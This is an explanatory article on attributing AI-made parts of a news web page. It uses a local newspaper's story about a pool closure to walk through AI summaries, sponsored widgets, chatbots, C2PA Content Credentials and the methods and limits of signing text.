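# Showing which parts of a web page were made by AI, and by whom

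## The parts of a web page and who supplies them

A browser assembles a web page on the reader's screen from text, images and code. Some of this material comes from the publisher, the organisation under whose name and address the page appears, and much of the rest comes from other companies. According to *Third Parties*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 survey of the web, more than nine in ten pages load something from at least one outside company, and the median page on a desktop computer makes 83 requests for such material.

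For years the outside material consisted mostly of advertising, visitor statistics, fonts and video players. AI systems now also write some of the text, at several points between the newsroom and the screen. The result is often a composite page, which the reader sees as a single thing although its parts come from different people, companies or AI systems. Weekly (2026), which proposed a way to mark AI text in a page's code, gave the simplest case, a human-written article beside a machine-written sidebar. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed on the way. Granular attribution means stating the origin of each part and naming the party behind it, instead of making one statement for the whole page.

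### A newspaper page with five parts

Suppose a town council votes to close the public swimming pool for a year of repairs, and the local newspaper publishes a story about the vote on its website. The page has five parts: a reporter's article, an AI summary above it, a box of sponsored links below it, a chatbot in the corner, and a second summary that the reader's browser makes on request.

The reporter wrote the article and an editor signed it off. No AI touched the article in the example, but readers of a real newspaper can't assume that. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025, which the researchers ran through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 9% of them, and 43% of the flagged articles mixed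 passages that looked human with passages that looked machine-made. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells Pangram, though an outside test they cite put its rate of false alarms below one in a thousand. Pangram also can't tell whether a reporter asked a model to polish a paragraph or to draft it. In a story from the Calexico Chronicle, the reporter's prose looked human, and the AI text was inside a quotation that a source had probably sent in.

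The newspaper's publishing system, the software in which staff write and publish stories, produced the summary above the article after the editor had gone home. WordPress, a common system of this kind, has an official but still experimental AI plugin that drafts titles, excerpts and summaries. Since July 2026, staff have been able to select many existing posts in a list and generate summaries for all of them at once, according to WordPress's change log for the plugin.

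The plugin contains no model. It uses a component that WordPress (2026) built into version 7.0, which sends each request to an AI company that the site's owner has chosen, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A programmer who builds a feature on this component can list preferred models, but if none is available the software uses any compatible one, so the programmer may not know whose model wrote the summary. The software includes the names of the company and the model in the full result, but a programmer can request the text alone and publish it without any record of its origin.

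Bloomberg began placing AI-written bullet points above its stories in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen of them by late March, according to a New York Times report relayed by Roush (2025) in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. In one case, the article correctly reported when President Trump would announce car tariffs, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. Bloomberg replied that its journalists control whether a summary appears, both before and after publication (Darcy, 2025). They can take a summary down, but that helps little if nobody reads it before the public does. At Terra, a Brazilian news portal, software drafts the summary inside the publishing system and a journalist can edit it before it is published, as Viana (2025) described in *The Summarizer API helps Bright Sites and Terra create engaging article summaries*.

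A widget below the article shows sponsored links with short teasers, such as "Pool owners are switching to this cover". A widget is a block of content that a supplier's code fills, and a supplier is any company other than the newspaper that provides a part of the page or the tool that writes it. Taboola, a large supplier of such widgets, offers advertisers AI tools that write the headlines and descriptions. Its competitor Outbrain has a tool that generates new titles from the title of the advertiser's page. An advertiser can therefore pay for a teaser that a supplier's tool wrote and that appears on a newspaper's page, possibly without any editor at the newspaper having seen it.

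Tracing such a sentence to its source is hard even for software. Outside code often loads more outside code, and HTTP Archive found a median chain of three links. Some suppliers also deliver their material through the publisher's own web address, so a program that checks where each piece came from attributes it to the publisher.

Some news sites also get their chatbot from a supplier. Taboola sells one called DeeperDive, which answers questions using the host newspaper's own articles. Digiday's *Taboola's next act* named HuffPost UK, Reach and the owner of USA Today among the customers. Other publishers have their own chatbots. Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026) listed chat tools at The Washington Post and Time. Editors cannot approve a chatbot's answers in advance, because each one is generated only when a reader asks. In CJR's *Locally Sourced Chum* (2025), an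 editor at the Swedish paper Aftonbladet, which ran an election chatbot in 2024, called this "a bit scary" for a newsroom used to controlling every number it prints. When CJR's writer tried DeeperDive on the USA Today site, it cited stories as "Article ID 5" and "Article ID 3", and an advertisement appeared above the links.

The last part is a summary that never passes through the newspaper. According to Apple's user guide, a reader using Safari, the browser on Apple's devices, can open a simplified view of the page and press a button marked "Summarize". Apple's software then writes the summary. 9to5Mac's *Safari gets Apple Intelligence upgrade in iOS 18.1 with new summarize feature* (2024) describes a test version that showed the summary at the top of the page on an iPhone and in a sidebar on larger devices. On the iPhone, that is about where a newspaper would put its own summary.

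A newer arrangement makes it harder to say who supplied a part of the page. Google's *Summarize with built-in AI* (2024) explains how a website can have a model inside the Chrome browser write a summary on the reader's own computer. On the site of The Standard, a London paper, the page requests the summary, the reader picks its style, and Google's model writes it. Two readers of one article may therefore get different summaries. MDN's *Summarizer API* notes that the model may differ between browsers, so changing browsers can also change the text. Publishers including The Washington Post and NPR were wary when Google showed them the tool in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026).

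### Method, maker and responsibility

A reader who finds a mistake on the swimming pool page may want to know whether a person, a model or both wrote the part that contains it. The reader may also want to know which person or company produced that part and with whose tool, who has to correct it, and who should receive the complaint.

A reporter's byline has traditionally settled all three in one line, which may be why people expect a short AI label to do the same. It cannot. "AI summary" gives the method and leaves the reader to guess the rest from the newspaper's name at the top of the page. "Powered by Taboola" gives a supplier, with no word on whether a model wrote the text or whether the newspaper stands behind it. For the example page, the answers come apart like this:

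| Part | Method | Maker | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | A person wrote it and an editor checked it | The reporter and the editor | The newspaper |
| Summary above the article | A model wrote it and nobody checked it | The newspaper, using an outside company's model | The newspaper |
| Teaser in the widget | A model wrote it from an advertiser's title | The advertiser, using the supplier's tool | The advertiser and the supplier, and the newspaper for giving them the space |
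| Chatbot's answer | A model wrote it in reply to the reader | The supplier, drawing on the newspaper's articles | Open to dispute between newspaper and supplier |
| Browser's summary | A model wrote it at the reader's request | The browser company | The browser company, if anyone |

The last column is a common-sense starting point. Courts and legislators may disagree with it, and EU law gives separate duties to the company that supplies an AI system and the one that uses it.

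### Labels, declarations, signatures and watermarks

A label is a notice about AI use that a reader can see without special tools, such as a line above the summary, an icon or a note under the byline. Somebody has to add it, and few do. Russell and colleagues checked 200 of their flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

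The other devices are machine-readable marks, information about origin that software can read but a reader normally cannot see. The simplest is an unsigned declaration in the page's code or in the data attached to a file. Anyone who can edit the page can add, change or delete it, and a false declaration looks just like a true one. One example is the ai-disclosure attribute that Weekly proposes for HTML, the language of web pages. A site would attach it to any element with one of four values, ranging from no AI involvement to fully automatic. A community group at W3C, the main standards body for the web, is discussing this kind of marking for portions of a page.

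A signed record adds a digital signature to the statement. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the content and the statement, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed and whether anything has changed since, because altering a single character makes the check fail. Content Credentials, which follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are the leading example. A valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true, since the signer may have signed something untrue. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, similarly notes that, in general, openness about origin gives people more information but does not itself make the content trustworthy.

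A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text, so it can survive when a website strips the data attached to a file. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, and others can only be found with a detector. NIST notes that a watermark may encode only its own presence, to show that a particular system generated the content. In that case a reader learns that AI generated the content, and perhaps whose model it was, but not who published it or who will correct it.

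### Why one notice for the whole page fails

If the newspaper prints "AI was used on this page" in the footer, the statement is true, but readers can't tell from it which parts were made with AI, who made each part, or who is responsible for it. The statement would be equally true if a model had written the whole article and a person had written the teasers. Readers might reasonably assume it refers to the article, which is the largest part of the page and the only one made without AI.

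Another weakness of the footer is that the newspaper writes it once, while the widget's content changes for each visitor and the chatbot and the browser produce their text after the page has loaded. A publisher can demand information from its suppliers and label the widget and the chatbot. It has no control over a summary that Safari makes, and only the browser company can label that summary.

Marking each part separately removes most of the ambiguity, but AI and people can both work on a single part. For example, a model drafts Terra's summaries and a journalist edits them, so the label needs to name both.

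### Putting blame and trust in the right place

Suppose an article correctly reports that a pool will close for one year, but the AI summary above it says the pool will close permanently. Readers who learn of the error assign blame correctly if they trust the summary less, and trust its makers less to produce summaries, but think no worse of the reporter or of parts that other companies made. A researcher could test this by asking people to rate each part of the page, and each party behind it, before and after they learn of the error.

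It is fair for the newspaper to lose some trust here, because its managers chose to publish summaries that nobody had read. A label that let them blame the model's manufacturer entirely would also fail the test. Readers should have less confidence in the newspaper's use of the tool, but trust its reporting as much as before. If the mistake is in Safari's summary instead, the newspaper did nothing to cause it and should lose no trust.

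One part of a page can also repeat an error from another. If the reporter had written "two years" and the AI summary had repeated it, the mistake would be the reporter's, even though the reader saw it first in the AI's box. So a reader needs to know what a part was based on as well as what wrote it.

An accurate report on a council meeting gives readers no reason to believe a teaser for pool covers on the same page, and only partial reason to believe the site's chatbot, which may garble the accurate articles it draws on. Suppliers have an interest in blurring this distinction. A product manager at Taboola told CJR that people visit a news site because they trust its brand and reporting, and that the DeeperDive chatbot gives them a reliable answer drawn only from that publisher's library. But the reporter earned that trust, and whether the chatbot deserves any depends on how well it answers.

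## Content Credentials: a signed record of which regions a machine made

A photo is one of the easiest parts of a web page to give a signed record of origin. Suppose the photographer took the picture of the swimming pool with a camera that supports Content Credentials, and a picture editor at the newspaper then used an AI tool to remove a tree from the background. Under the C2PA standard, the editing program can store a signed statement in the photo file that AI made this change, along with the exact area it affected. C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation with more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

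### How a manifest ties its statements to one file

A manifest is one signed record. C2PA (2025) divides it into a set of statements about the file, a claim that gathers the statements together, and a signature on the claim. (C2PA's own word for the statements is "assertions".)

The January 2026 version of the technical standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), uses a camera as its example. When the photographer takes the picture, the camera's software records details of the camera and makes a small preview image. It also computes a fingerprint of the picture, called a hash, and adds it as another statement. The software then writes the claim, which lists each statement with its hash. It signs the claim with a secret key and stores the whole manifest in the photo file.

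A validator, the software that checks the record, verifies the signature on the claim. It then recomputes the hash of each statement and of the picture to detect whether someone has altered a statement or the picture.

The manifest is usually stored inside the file it describes, so a hash of the whole file would have to include itself. The software avoids this by reserving a space for the manifest, hashing everything outside that space, and then writing the manifest into it.

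An ordinary manifest must contain exactly one hash of this kind and a list of actions, meaning what people or programs did to the file. The hash matches only one exact file, so it does not match the smaller copy of the photo that a website may make for phones. The website's software would have to write a new manifest for the copy, but many sites drop the record instead.

### Actions and ingredients

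Each entry in the list of actions can include a time, the name of the software that did the work, and a code for how the content was produced. The list must begin with either "created", for something new, or "opened", for an existing file.

The pool photo would have two manifests. The camera's manifest begins with "created". When the picture editor loads the photo, the editing program starts a second manifest, which begins with "opened" and points back to the camera's version. Its next entry is "edited", with the name of the AI tool and the time of the change. The finished file holds both manifests, and the newer one is active. A validator can check the camera's signature, but it can compare only the active manifest's hash with the picture, because the file no longer contains the camera's original image.

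C2PA calls the earlier version an ingredient. An ingredient can be a parent, a component or an input. A parent is the file that the current one derives from, and an "opened" action must point to exactly one. A component is a file inserted into another file, and a "placed" action must point to at least one. If the reference is missing or points to the wrong kind of ingredient, the validator rejects the manifest.

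Components let one file carry the records of several makers. For example, the newspaper's designer might start with a blank canvas and place the pool photo on it beside an AI-made drawing of the renovated building. The new graphic's manifest would list one "created" action followed by two "placed" actions. If the drawing came with its own manifest, the graphic can hold it along with the photo's manifests, so software can trace the photo and the drawing to whoever signed each one. The program that adds an ingredient also validates it and stores the result, so a later reader can tell whether the drawing's record was valid when the designer used it.

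An input is material that went into an AI system, such as a prompt or a reference image. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) shows how to store a prompt, a reference image and even the model's settings, and warns that prompts can contain personal data. The definition of an input is broad enough to include the reporter's article when a model summarises it. Recording the article as an input would help a reader work out whether a mistake in the summary began with the model or with the reporter.

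### Digital source types

The digital source type is a code for how content was made, taken from a list kept by IPTC, the press-standards body. C2PA uses three of the list's values for generative AI. "Trained algorithmic media" means a model made the whole thing without directly using existing media. "Composite with trained algorithmic media" means a model changed or improved something that already existed, such as the pool photo. "Composite synthetic" means a mixture of elements, at least one of which came from generative AI, such as the designer's graphic. A fourth value, "human edits", marks work by a person.

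The codes attach to individual actions, so one file can record an AI step followed by a human one. If a model draws the renovated pool and the designer then repaints the sky by hand, the second manifest has an "edited" action with the code for human edits, and the first manifest still records the model's work.

The value's meaning is somewhat unclear, because C2PA defines the three AI values as descriptions of a whole file but attaches them to single steps. In one of the white paper's examples, a program enhances an existing file with AI, and that step has the value for fully generated media. In another, a program uses AI to remove something from a photo, and that step has the value for AI-modified media. Software that displayed only the value could therefore describe a sharpened photograph as entirely machine-made. To avoid this, it would also have to show that the list of actions began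 with "opened".

### Regions of interest

The action and the source type don't show where in a file the AI worked, so an action can also have a field called "changes", which holds one or more regions of interest. A region can have a name and a plain-language description, but the essential part is a range, which software uses to find the region.

A spatial range marks an area of a picture as a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or percentages of the picture's size. A temporal range marks a stretch of a recording, with times counted from its beginning or given in clock time. One example in the white paper marks seconds 68 to 72 of a song, where AI replaced a vocal phrase.

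A frame range marks numbered frames of a video or pages of a document. Numbering starts at zero, so a record of changes to pages 27 to 30 covers the pages a reader would call 28 to 31. A textual range marks part of a document's structure, such as a paragraph or table cell, and can specify particular characters within it. The January standard adds a range for an identified item, such as the second track of a video file.

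An action can combine several ranges. The white paper describes a video in which AI replaced one speaker's face from second 32.5 to second 47. The record gives the time span and a rectangle that covers 30% of the picture's width and 45% of its height. C2PA has not defined how software should use a combination of ranges. Viewing software could reasonably draw a box on the screen during that time, but the standard does not require this.

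In the white paper's photo example, a tree is removed from a picture. ExampleGenAI Studio, a fictional program C2PA invented for the example, opens the photo at 10:00 and edits it a minute and a half later. The edit has the source type for AI-modified media. Its "changes" field contains a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with its corner 320 pixels across and 85 down. A description records that the area used to contain a tree. A viewer can use these numbers to outline the edited area on the picture.

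A reader of the pool story would learn from that outline that this step did not change the people, the water or the building, which are all outside it. The rectangle also includes whatever surrounded the tree, so some of the marked pixels may be original. A polygon can follow an irregular shape more closely, and the white paper uses one with five corners for a car that AI added to a scene.

If the newspaper's website shows the photo at half size, the correct rectangle starts 160 pixels from the left and is about 208 pixels wide, so the original pixel values would mark the wrong area. C2PA prefers percentages for pictures that someone may resize later.

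In the white paper's document example, an AI writing assistant generates paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF. The manifest has an "edited" action with the assistant's name, and a textual range covering those paragraphs. The region is named "AI-Generated Executive Summary". A PDF viewer could shade those paragraphs and leave the rest of the section unmarked.

This works only if the PDF has tags, a hidden outline that identifies each heading and paragraph. In a PDF without tags, the record has to give a page number and a rectangle. The example uses an area on page 3 that is 6.5 inches wide and about two inches high. The mark covers everything inside the rectangle, including any sentence a person wrote.

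Even with tags, the program that writes the record and the program that reads it have to count sections the same way. The white paper calls the first section of its PDF section 1, but a similar example in the January standard refers to section 0, which exists only if the count starts from zero. A program that uses one convention could shade the wrong section when it reads a record written with the other.

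Regions can also mark what a person did. If a model drafts three paragraphs and an editor rewrites the last one, the list can record an AI edit covering all three and then a human edit covering the last. The reader would see that both worked on that paragraph, but not how many of the model's words remain.

#### When the region is missing

C2PA recommends recording the region whenever AI worked on only part of a file and the tool can record the place precisely. Some tools don't work in clearly defined areas, though, and their makers may omit the "changes" field without making the record invalid. A missing region may therefore mean that AI altered the whole picture, or that it altered one corner and the program didn't track where. Viewing software that assumes the whole picture was altered may overstate the AI's part, and a reader who sees no outline may assume that nothing important changed.

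The white paper's region examples are a JPEG photo, a PNG image, two kinds of PDF, a video and an audio recording. None is a web page. The January standard adds examples for Word and Excel files. A textual range uses the same sort of address as a link that jumps to a place within a page, such as the summary box on the newspaper's site, but C2PA's notes on these addresses refer only to the versions for XML and PDF documents.

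The larger obstacle is that a manifest's hash needs a fixed set of data, and the pool page changes with each visitor's teasers and each answer from the chatbot. The standard counts dynamically generated data as a kind of file, and a single manifest can cover a collection of files, such as a folder of training data for a model. The newspaper could therefore sign a particular version of some parts of the page, but it could not sign a teaser that Taboola has yet to choose. Signing only the article's text is more practical, and C2PA has a method for hiding a manifest among the characters.

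### By whom

The signature on the pool photo may well belong to a software company rather than the newspaper or the photographer. The signer is whoever holds the secret key, and a certificate attached to the signature identifies them. The program that assembles the manifest, which C2PA calls the claim generator, signs on the signer's behalf. The Creator Assertions Working Group's draft *Identity Assertion* (2024) described the usual signer as the vendor of the software or hardware that made the record.

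C2PA chose this division of labour deliberately. In slides for W3C, C2PA (2024) explained under the heading "The How not the Who" that it had removed references to the identity of people and organisations from its standard. The Creator Assertions Working Group took over that subject. It designed an optional statement in which a named person or organisation documents their connection to the file. The reader's software can check this statement independently of the program that built the manifest.

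For the retouched pool photo, a full record might contain these entries:

| Entry | What it identifies | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The holder of the key | The company that makes the editing program |
| Claim generator | The program that assembled the manifest | The editing program |
| Software agent | The program that carried out one action | The AI retouching tool |
| Model, in the AI disclosure | The model behind that action | An image model from another company |
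| Human oversight level, in the AI disclosure | How far people were involved | Human-validated |
| Identity statement, an optional extra | A named person or organisation | The newspaper |

A manifest can easily lack the last three rows. The newspaper would then publish a photo whose signed record contains the supplier's name but not the newspaper's. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* announced that from August 2026 the company's design and document programs would automatically attach C2PA records to AI-generated and AI-edited content. A newspaper that uses these programs may publish such records without anyone on staff deciding to.

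The two rows about the AI disclosure come from a statement called c2pa.ai-disclosure, new in version 2.4 of the standard. Each statement attaches to a particular action or ingredient, so a file that two models worked on can have two. It has fields for the model's type, its name and an identifier such as a web address, but C2PA requires only the type. Google (2026) lists ONNX, a file format for models, and Flax, a programming library, as example types in its published code for the statement. A supplier could therefore fill in the required field correctly without telling the reader whose model it was.

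The oversight level is also optional, and its three possible values mean fully autonomous, guided by a prompt, and validated by a human. The last value doesn't identify the human, their employer or what they checked, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an editor approved the image. The person might have been an employee of the AI company who checked whether the image was sharp, or the newspaper's picture editor, who compared it with the original. The difference matters to the newspaper's readers because only the picture editor could have known what the pool looks like.

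#### Statements that the signer doesn't stand behind

The signature covers every statement in the manifest, but C2PA attributes to the signer only the statements that the claim lists as "created". Those listed as "gathered" came from elsewhere, such as another program or a person typing into a form, and the signer vouches only for having included them.

C2PA illustrates the difference with a photo's location. A camera may write GPS coordinates into the ordinary data of a photo file, and the hash may protect them from later changes, but the signer is not responsible for their accuracy. If the signer copies the coordinates into a created statement, it asserts them itself. *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide by the Content Authenticity Initiative, includes an example entry with the capture time and camera model that has its "created" setting off.

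The list of actions can go in either place. If the entry "edited with AI" is in the gathered list, the company that signed the record has not itself stated that AI edited the photo. A viewer that prints the company's name beside that entry without showing which list it came from wrongly attributes the statement to the company.

### One party vouching for another

Many AI services return an image without a manifest. If the newspaper's designer uses such a service to make the drawing of the renovated pool for the graphic, the design program has no signed record from the service to include. But if the program called the service itself, it can still identify the drawing's source.

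For this case, C2PA lets the signer attach a digital source type directly to the ingredient. In the white paper's example, a background photo has the value for fully generated media, and its description notes that the signer declared this. The program cannot add such a declaration to an ingredient if it also links to that ingredient's own manifest. If both are present, the check fails.

The declaration gives the reader information that would otherwise be missing, but it is one party's claim about another's work. The image service has signed nothing and may not know the graphic exists. If the drawing is actually a stock illustration by a person, the signer of the graphic is at fault, though a reader would probably blame the image service. A viewer could prevent this by showing "AI-made, according to the signer" for a declared ingredient and "AI-made, signed by the service" for one with its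 own manifest.

A program may also use the same field to shorten a long history, replacing a branch of older manifests with a single declaration of the source type. The reader then has one company's summary instead of signatures from several, so it matters more who signed it. A later signer can also remove individual statements from an ingredient's manifest, as long as the new claim lists the removals. Under the January standard, the signer cannot remove the list of actions or the hash of the file.

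### What a valid signature proves

C2PA defines three grades for a manifest. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if it also hasn't been changed since signing, its signature checks out, and the certificate was in force and not revoked when the manifest was signed. It is trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on a list that the validator accepts. The file is valid when its content still matches the hash in a valid or trusted manifest. A timestamp from an independent service lets a manifest stay valid after the certificate expires.

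The difference between valid and trusted matters because anyone can make a certificate. A forger could generate a picture of a flooded pool, write a manifest that lists a camera as its source, and sign it with a homemade certificate that names a camera company. The result could pass as valid, because the forger did sign it and nobody has altered it since. It would not be trusted, because no recognised authority issued the certificate.

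C2PA keeps the main list of recognised authorities, which issue certificates to makers of hardware and software. An authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy to be listed. Companies that want official recognition for their products sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that the products follow the standard and meet its security requirements, as C2PA explained in 2025. The certificate records the security level that the product reached. These checks cover how well a company's program makes records and protects its keys, but not whether a newspaper that uses the program is careful or honest.

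Validators must include C2PA's list and may accept others. They should let users add authorities, and may let users keep a private address book of trusted individual signers. Two readers can therefore get different results for the same photo. Suppose a local newspaper signs with a certificate from an authority that isn't on C2PA's list. A reader's validator may report the record as trusted if the reader has added that authority, but otherwise only as valid.

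A trusted signature doesn't make the statements true, and C2PA itself says that credentials don't indicate whether they are. An honest signer can also miss something. Suppose the picture editor removed the tree with an AI tool that keeps no records, then opened the result in a program that does. The new manifest would show that someone opened a file and perhaps cropped it, but it wouldn't mention AI, even though every entry was accurate and the signature was trusted.

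C2PA acknowledges that histories can have gaps like this one, but argues that readers can still trust the file based on who signed it last. That argument is reasonable if the last signer is a newspaper that examined the picture, but much weaker if it is a software company whose program signs whatever its customers open. The weaker case may be common, because the standard makes identifying people and publishers optional.

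*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) called the standard promising but advised against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA had already defended its certificates against critics by pointing out that PDF signatures and secure websites have used the same technology for decades. That answers a worry about the certificates, but if a freelancer's photo has a record that begins with "opened" and no camera manifest behind it, the newspaper's picture desk would still have to ask the freelancer what happened to the picture before then.

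## Signing text on a web page: what survives copying, editing and false claims

A photo can stay in a single file from the picture desk to the reader's phone, but a news story rarely does. The reporter writes the article about the swimming pool in a word processor, the publishing system converts it to HTML, and a reader may paste three sentences of it into an email. Each step changes the data that a signature has to match.

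C2PA added manifests for plain text in version 2.3 of its standard, from January 2026. Version 2.4 has three methods for text: an element in a page's HTML, invisible characters in plain text, and a marked block in structured text such as computer code. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* compares them. Encypher sells signing services and describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification. All three methods rely on a hash of the text, just as a photo's manifest relies on a hash of the picture.

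### An element in the page's code

The newspaper can put a manifest in the head of the page, a part of the code that the browser reads but doesn't display. It can embed the whole manifest in a script element or, as C2PA prefers, use a link element to give the address of a manifest stored elsewhere.

The two forms differ in what the hash covers, according to the documentation for writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a programming library for this method. With a script element, the software hashes everything except that element. With a link, the software inserts the link first and then hashes the whole page, so nobody can point the link at a different manifest without making the check fail.

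In both cases the hash covers the exact bytes of the page. If a publishing system replaces single quotation marks in the code with double ones, or removes extra spaces, the check fails even though the reader sees the same words. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of a page close to its readers, can cause the same failure. writerslogic considers this correct because rewriting the code changes the content. It advises publishers to add the manifest after every other program has finished processing the page.

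An editor who changes "one year" to "two years" therefore has to get the page signed again. Linking to the manifest makes that easier, since the newspaper can put a new manifest at the old address without changing the page again.

The manifest is in the head of the page, so copying a paragraph leaves it behind. Many systems strip scripts from pages for security, which removes the manifest too. A validator then treats the page as unsigned and reports no error, so readers can't tell that the newspaper signed it.

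### Invisible characters in plain text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A selector normally follows a visible character and specifies which form of it to display, such as the coloured version of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns one selector to each value and writes the manifest as a long run of selectors, preferably after the last visible word.

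The run of invisible characters can be much larger than the article itself. A 5,000-byte manifest becomes about 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web. A 500-word article takes up about 3,000 bytes.

To check the record, a validator removes the run of invisible characters, converts the remaining text to a standard form and hashes it. Computers can store a letter such as "é" in two ways, and without the conversion, switching from one to the other would change the hash even though the article is the same.

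If a reader copies the whole story, the manifest goes with it, provided that the receiving program keeps the invisible characters. Copying only the first paragraph leaves the manifest behind, but copying the last paragraph to its very end may pick up the complete manifest with only a fraction of the text. The hash check then fails, just as it would if somebody had tampered with the article, so a reader who quoted the paragraph accurately appears to have altered it.

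An editor who changes a word also breaks the match. A publishing system that deletes all invisible characters leaves unsigned text, and one that deletes only some of them leaves a damaged record, for which C2PA has a separate error code. The January standard includes an error code for text with more than one record, such as two signed stories pasted into one document, but it also specifies how validators should choose among several records. Whichever rule a program follows, the combined text won't match either story's hash.

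Some Unicode experts object to the whole method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the committee that maintains Unicode that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules for variation selectors. The committee had recently discussed another proposal for invisible AI marks, and largely agreed with a working group's view that such information belongs in a layer above the text. The group noted that Unicode had already abandoned several similar experiments, partly because hidden characters can disrupt searching and text display. Constable and Hadley conceded that C2PA's design probably avoids those two faults. They still object that it breaks Unicode's rules, which matters in practice because a program that cleans up selectors with no proper character to modify would be following those rules.

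The C2PA standard advises using the method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another programming library. Web pages can use the HTML method instead.

### A marked block in structured text

The third method is for files that allow comments, which are notes that a program ignores. The block begins with "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST", ends with "END C2PA MANIFEST", and contains either a manifest or its address. writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text* lists comment styles for programming languages, Markdown (a simple format in which many journalists and programmers write) and WebVTT (a format for video captions). In Markdown, the block can also go in the front matter, a few lines at the top for details such as the title and date.

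Developers of software for this method disagree about what the hash covers. The *c2pa_html* documentation describes structured text as having no element to exclude, so the hash would cover the whole file. Encypher's library excludes the block. If the block holds the manifest, the software has to exclude it, as it does with a photo. If the block holds only an address, either approach works, but a program that uses one would reject files signed using the other.

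For the pool story, the signature in the block would cover the newsroom's file, not the published page. If the reporter writes in Markdown, the publishing system converts the file to HTML, which changes every line and usually drops the front matter. An editor could still use the signature to check that nobody altered the draft before publication.

| Method | A reader copies one paragraph | An editor changes a word | A publishing system cleans the text |
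|---|---|---|---|
| Script or link in HTML | No record | Check fails | Check fails, or no record if the element is gone |
| Invisible characters | No record, or a failed check if the copy includes the end | Check fails | No record, or a damaged one |
| Marked block | No record, unless the copy includes the block | Check fails | Check fails or no record |

### What a signature on the pool page could cover

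No single file contains everything the reader sees on the page. The closest is the HTML document that the newspaper's server sends. It contains the reporter's article, and also the summary if the publishing system wrote it in advance. For the widget and the chatbot, it contains only the code that calls the suppliers' servers, and for the photo, only an address.

A signature on that document therefore covers less than it appears to. Taboola can replace every teaser on the page without breaking the signature, because the instruction to load the teasers stays the same. The chatbot's answers can also change without breaking it. If a browser showed "signed by the newspaper" at the top of the window, the label would be accurate for the HTML file, but many readers would think it also applied to the teaser for pool covers.

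In other arrangements the signature breaks too easily. Some publishers have their own server insert the teasers before it sends the page. Each visitor then gets a different document, and the publisher would have to sign every one. It can't sign the page with a gap where the teasers go because, according to C2PA, the January standard lets this kind of hash leave out only the manifest or data about the file, such as the time a photo was taken.

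Alternatively, each maker could sign its own part. The newspaper would sign the article, Taboola would sign each teaser, and the chatbot's supplier would sign each answer as its server produced it. Correcting the summary would then leave the article's signature intact, and a reader who found a mistake could see who had signed the faulty part.

When the parts of a page are signed separately, each signature covers only its own words. A correctly signed summary of last year's story about the pool could therefore appear above this year's article, and every check would pass. A signature on the whole page would tie the summary to its article, so the newspaper would ideally use both kinds of signature.

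In a PDF, C2PA lets a separate manifest attach to a single image, font or other piece of content, and recommends that the manifest for the whole document list it as a component. In a PDF edition of the pool story, the drawing of the renovated building could keep the signature of the AI service that made it, while the newspaper's signature covers the whole document. The HTML method doesn't allow this. A page may have only one script or link with a manifest, and a validator rejects a page with two.

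Each maker could instead sign its text with invisible characters. But these characters mark only where the signed text ends, and a program checking the signature would also need to find where it begins. On a page with a headline, a summary and an article, the program would have to get that from the page's code, so whoever controls the code would also control where each signed text begins.

C2PA has a method for signing content that is still being produced, but only for one family of video formats. A broadcaster can create a temporary key for a live programme, vouch for that key in a signed manifest, and use it to sign each short segment as it goes out. The segments are numbered so that nobody can rearrange them. In C2PA's example, the key works for 65 minutes. A chatbot conversation is also sent out as it is produced, so a supplier could in principle sign answers the same way, but these rules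 don't cover text.

### True records, false records and stolen authority

Suppose the newspaper manages to sign its AI summary, and the record correctly identifies the model, the publishing system and the newspaper. Every check passes, but the summary still wrongly says the pool will close permanently. C2PA's explainer describes a badge that tells the user the content and its provenance are "authentic and intact". A reader could easily take "authentic" to mean that the pool is closing permanently.

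A record with a valid signature can also be false. If a freelancer pastes a model's draft into the publishing system and the system records a human author, the signature preserves the error. Text is more exposed to this than photography. A camera can at least record that light reached its sensor, but a text editor receives the same keystrokes whether the writer is composing a sentence or retyping one from a chatbot on another screen.

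An optional field in the C2PA standard could make such declarations more honest. It lets the signer state where a piece of information came from, such as the signer's own software, a remote server or a person's entry. A newspaper could mark "written by a person" as a human entry, and readers would know that the statement rests on someone's word. If the signer leaves the field out, the standard treats the signer as the source. The program that displays the record is allowed to ignore the field, so readers may never see the distinction.

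Validators produce more detail than a badge can show. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which defines a format for validators' reports, includes an example with five successes and two failures. The signature was valid, the certificate was in date, and the content matched its hash. But the signer's certificate was untrusted, and the list of actions didn't start with "created" or "opened" as it should. A program that displayed only the first result would show "signature valid" for a record from an unknown signer.

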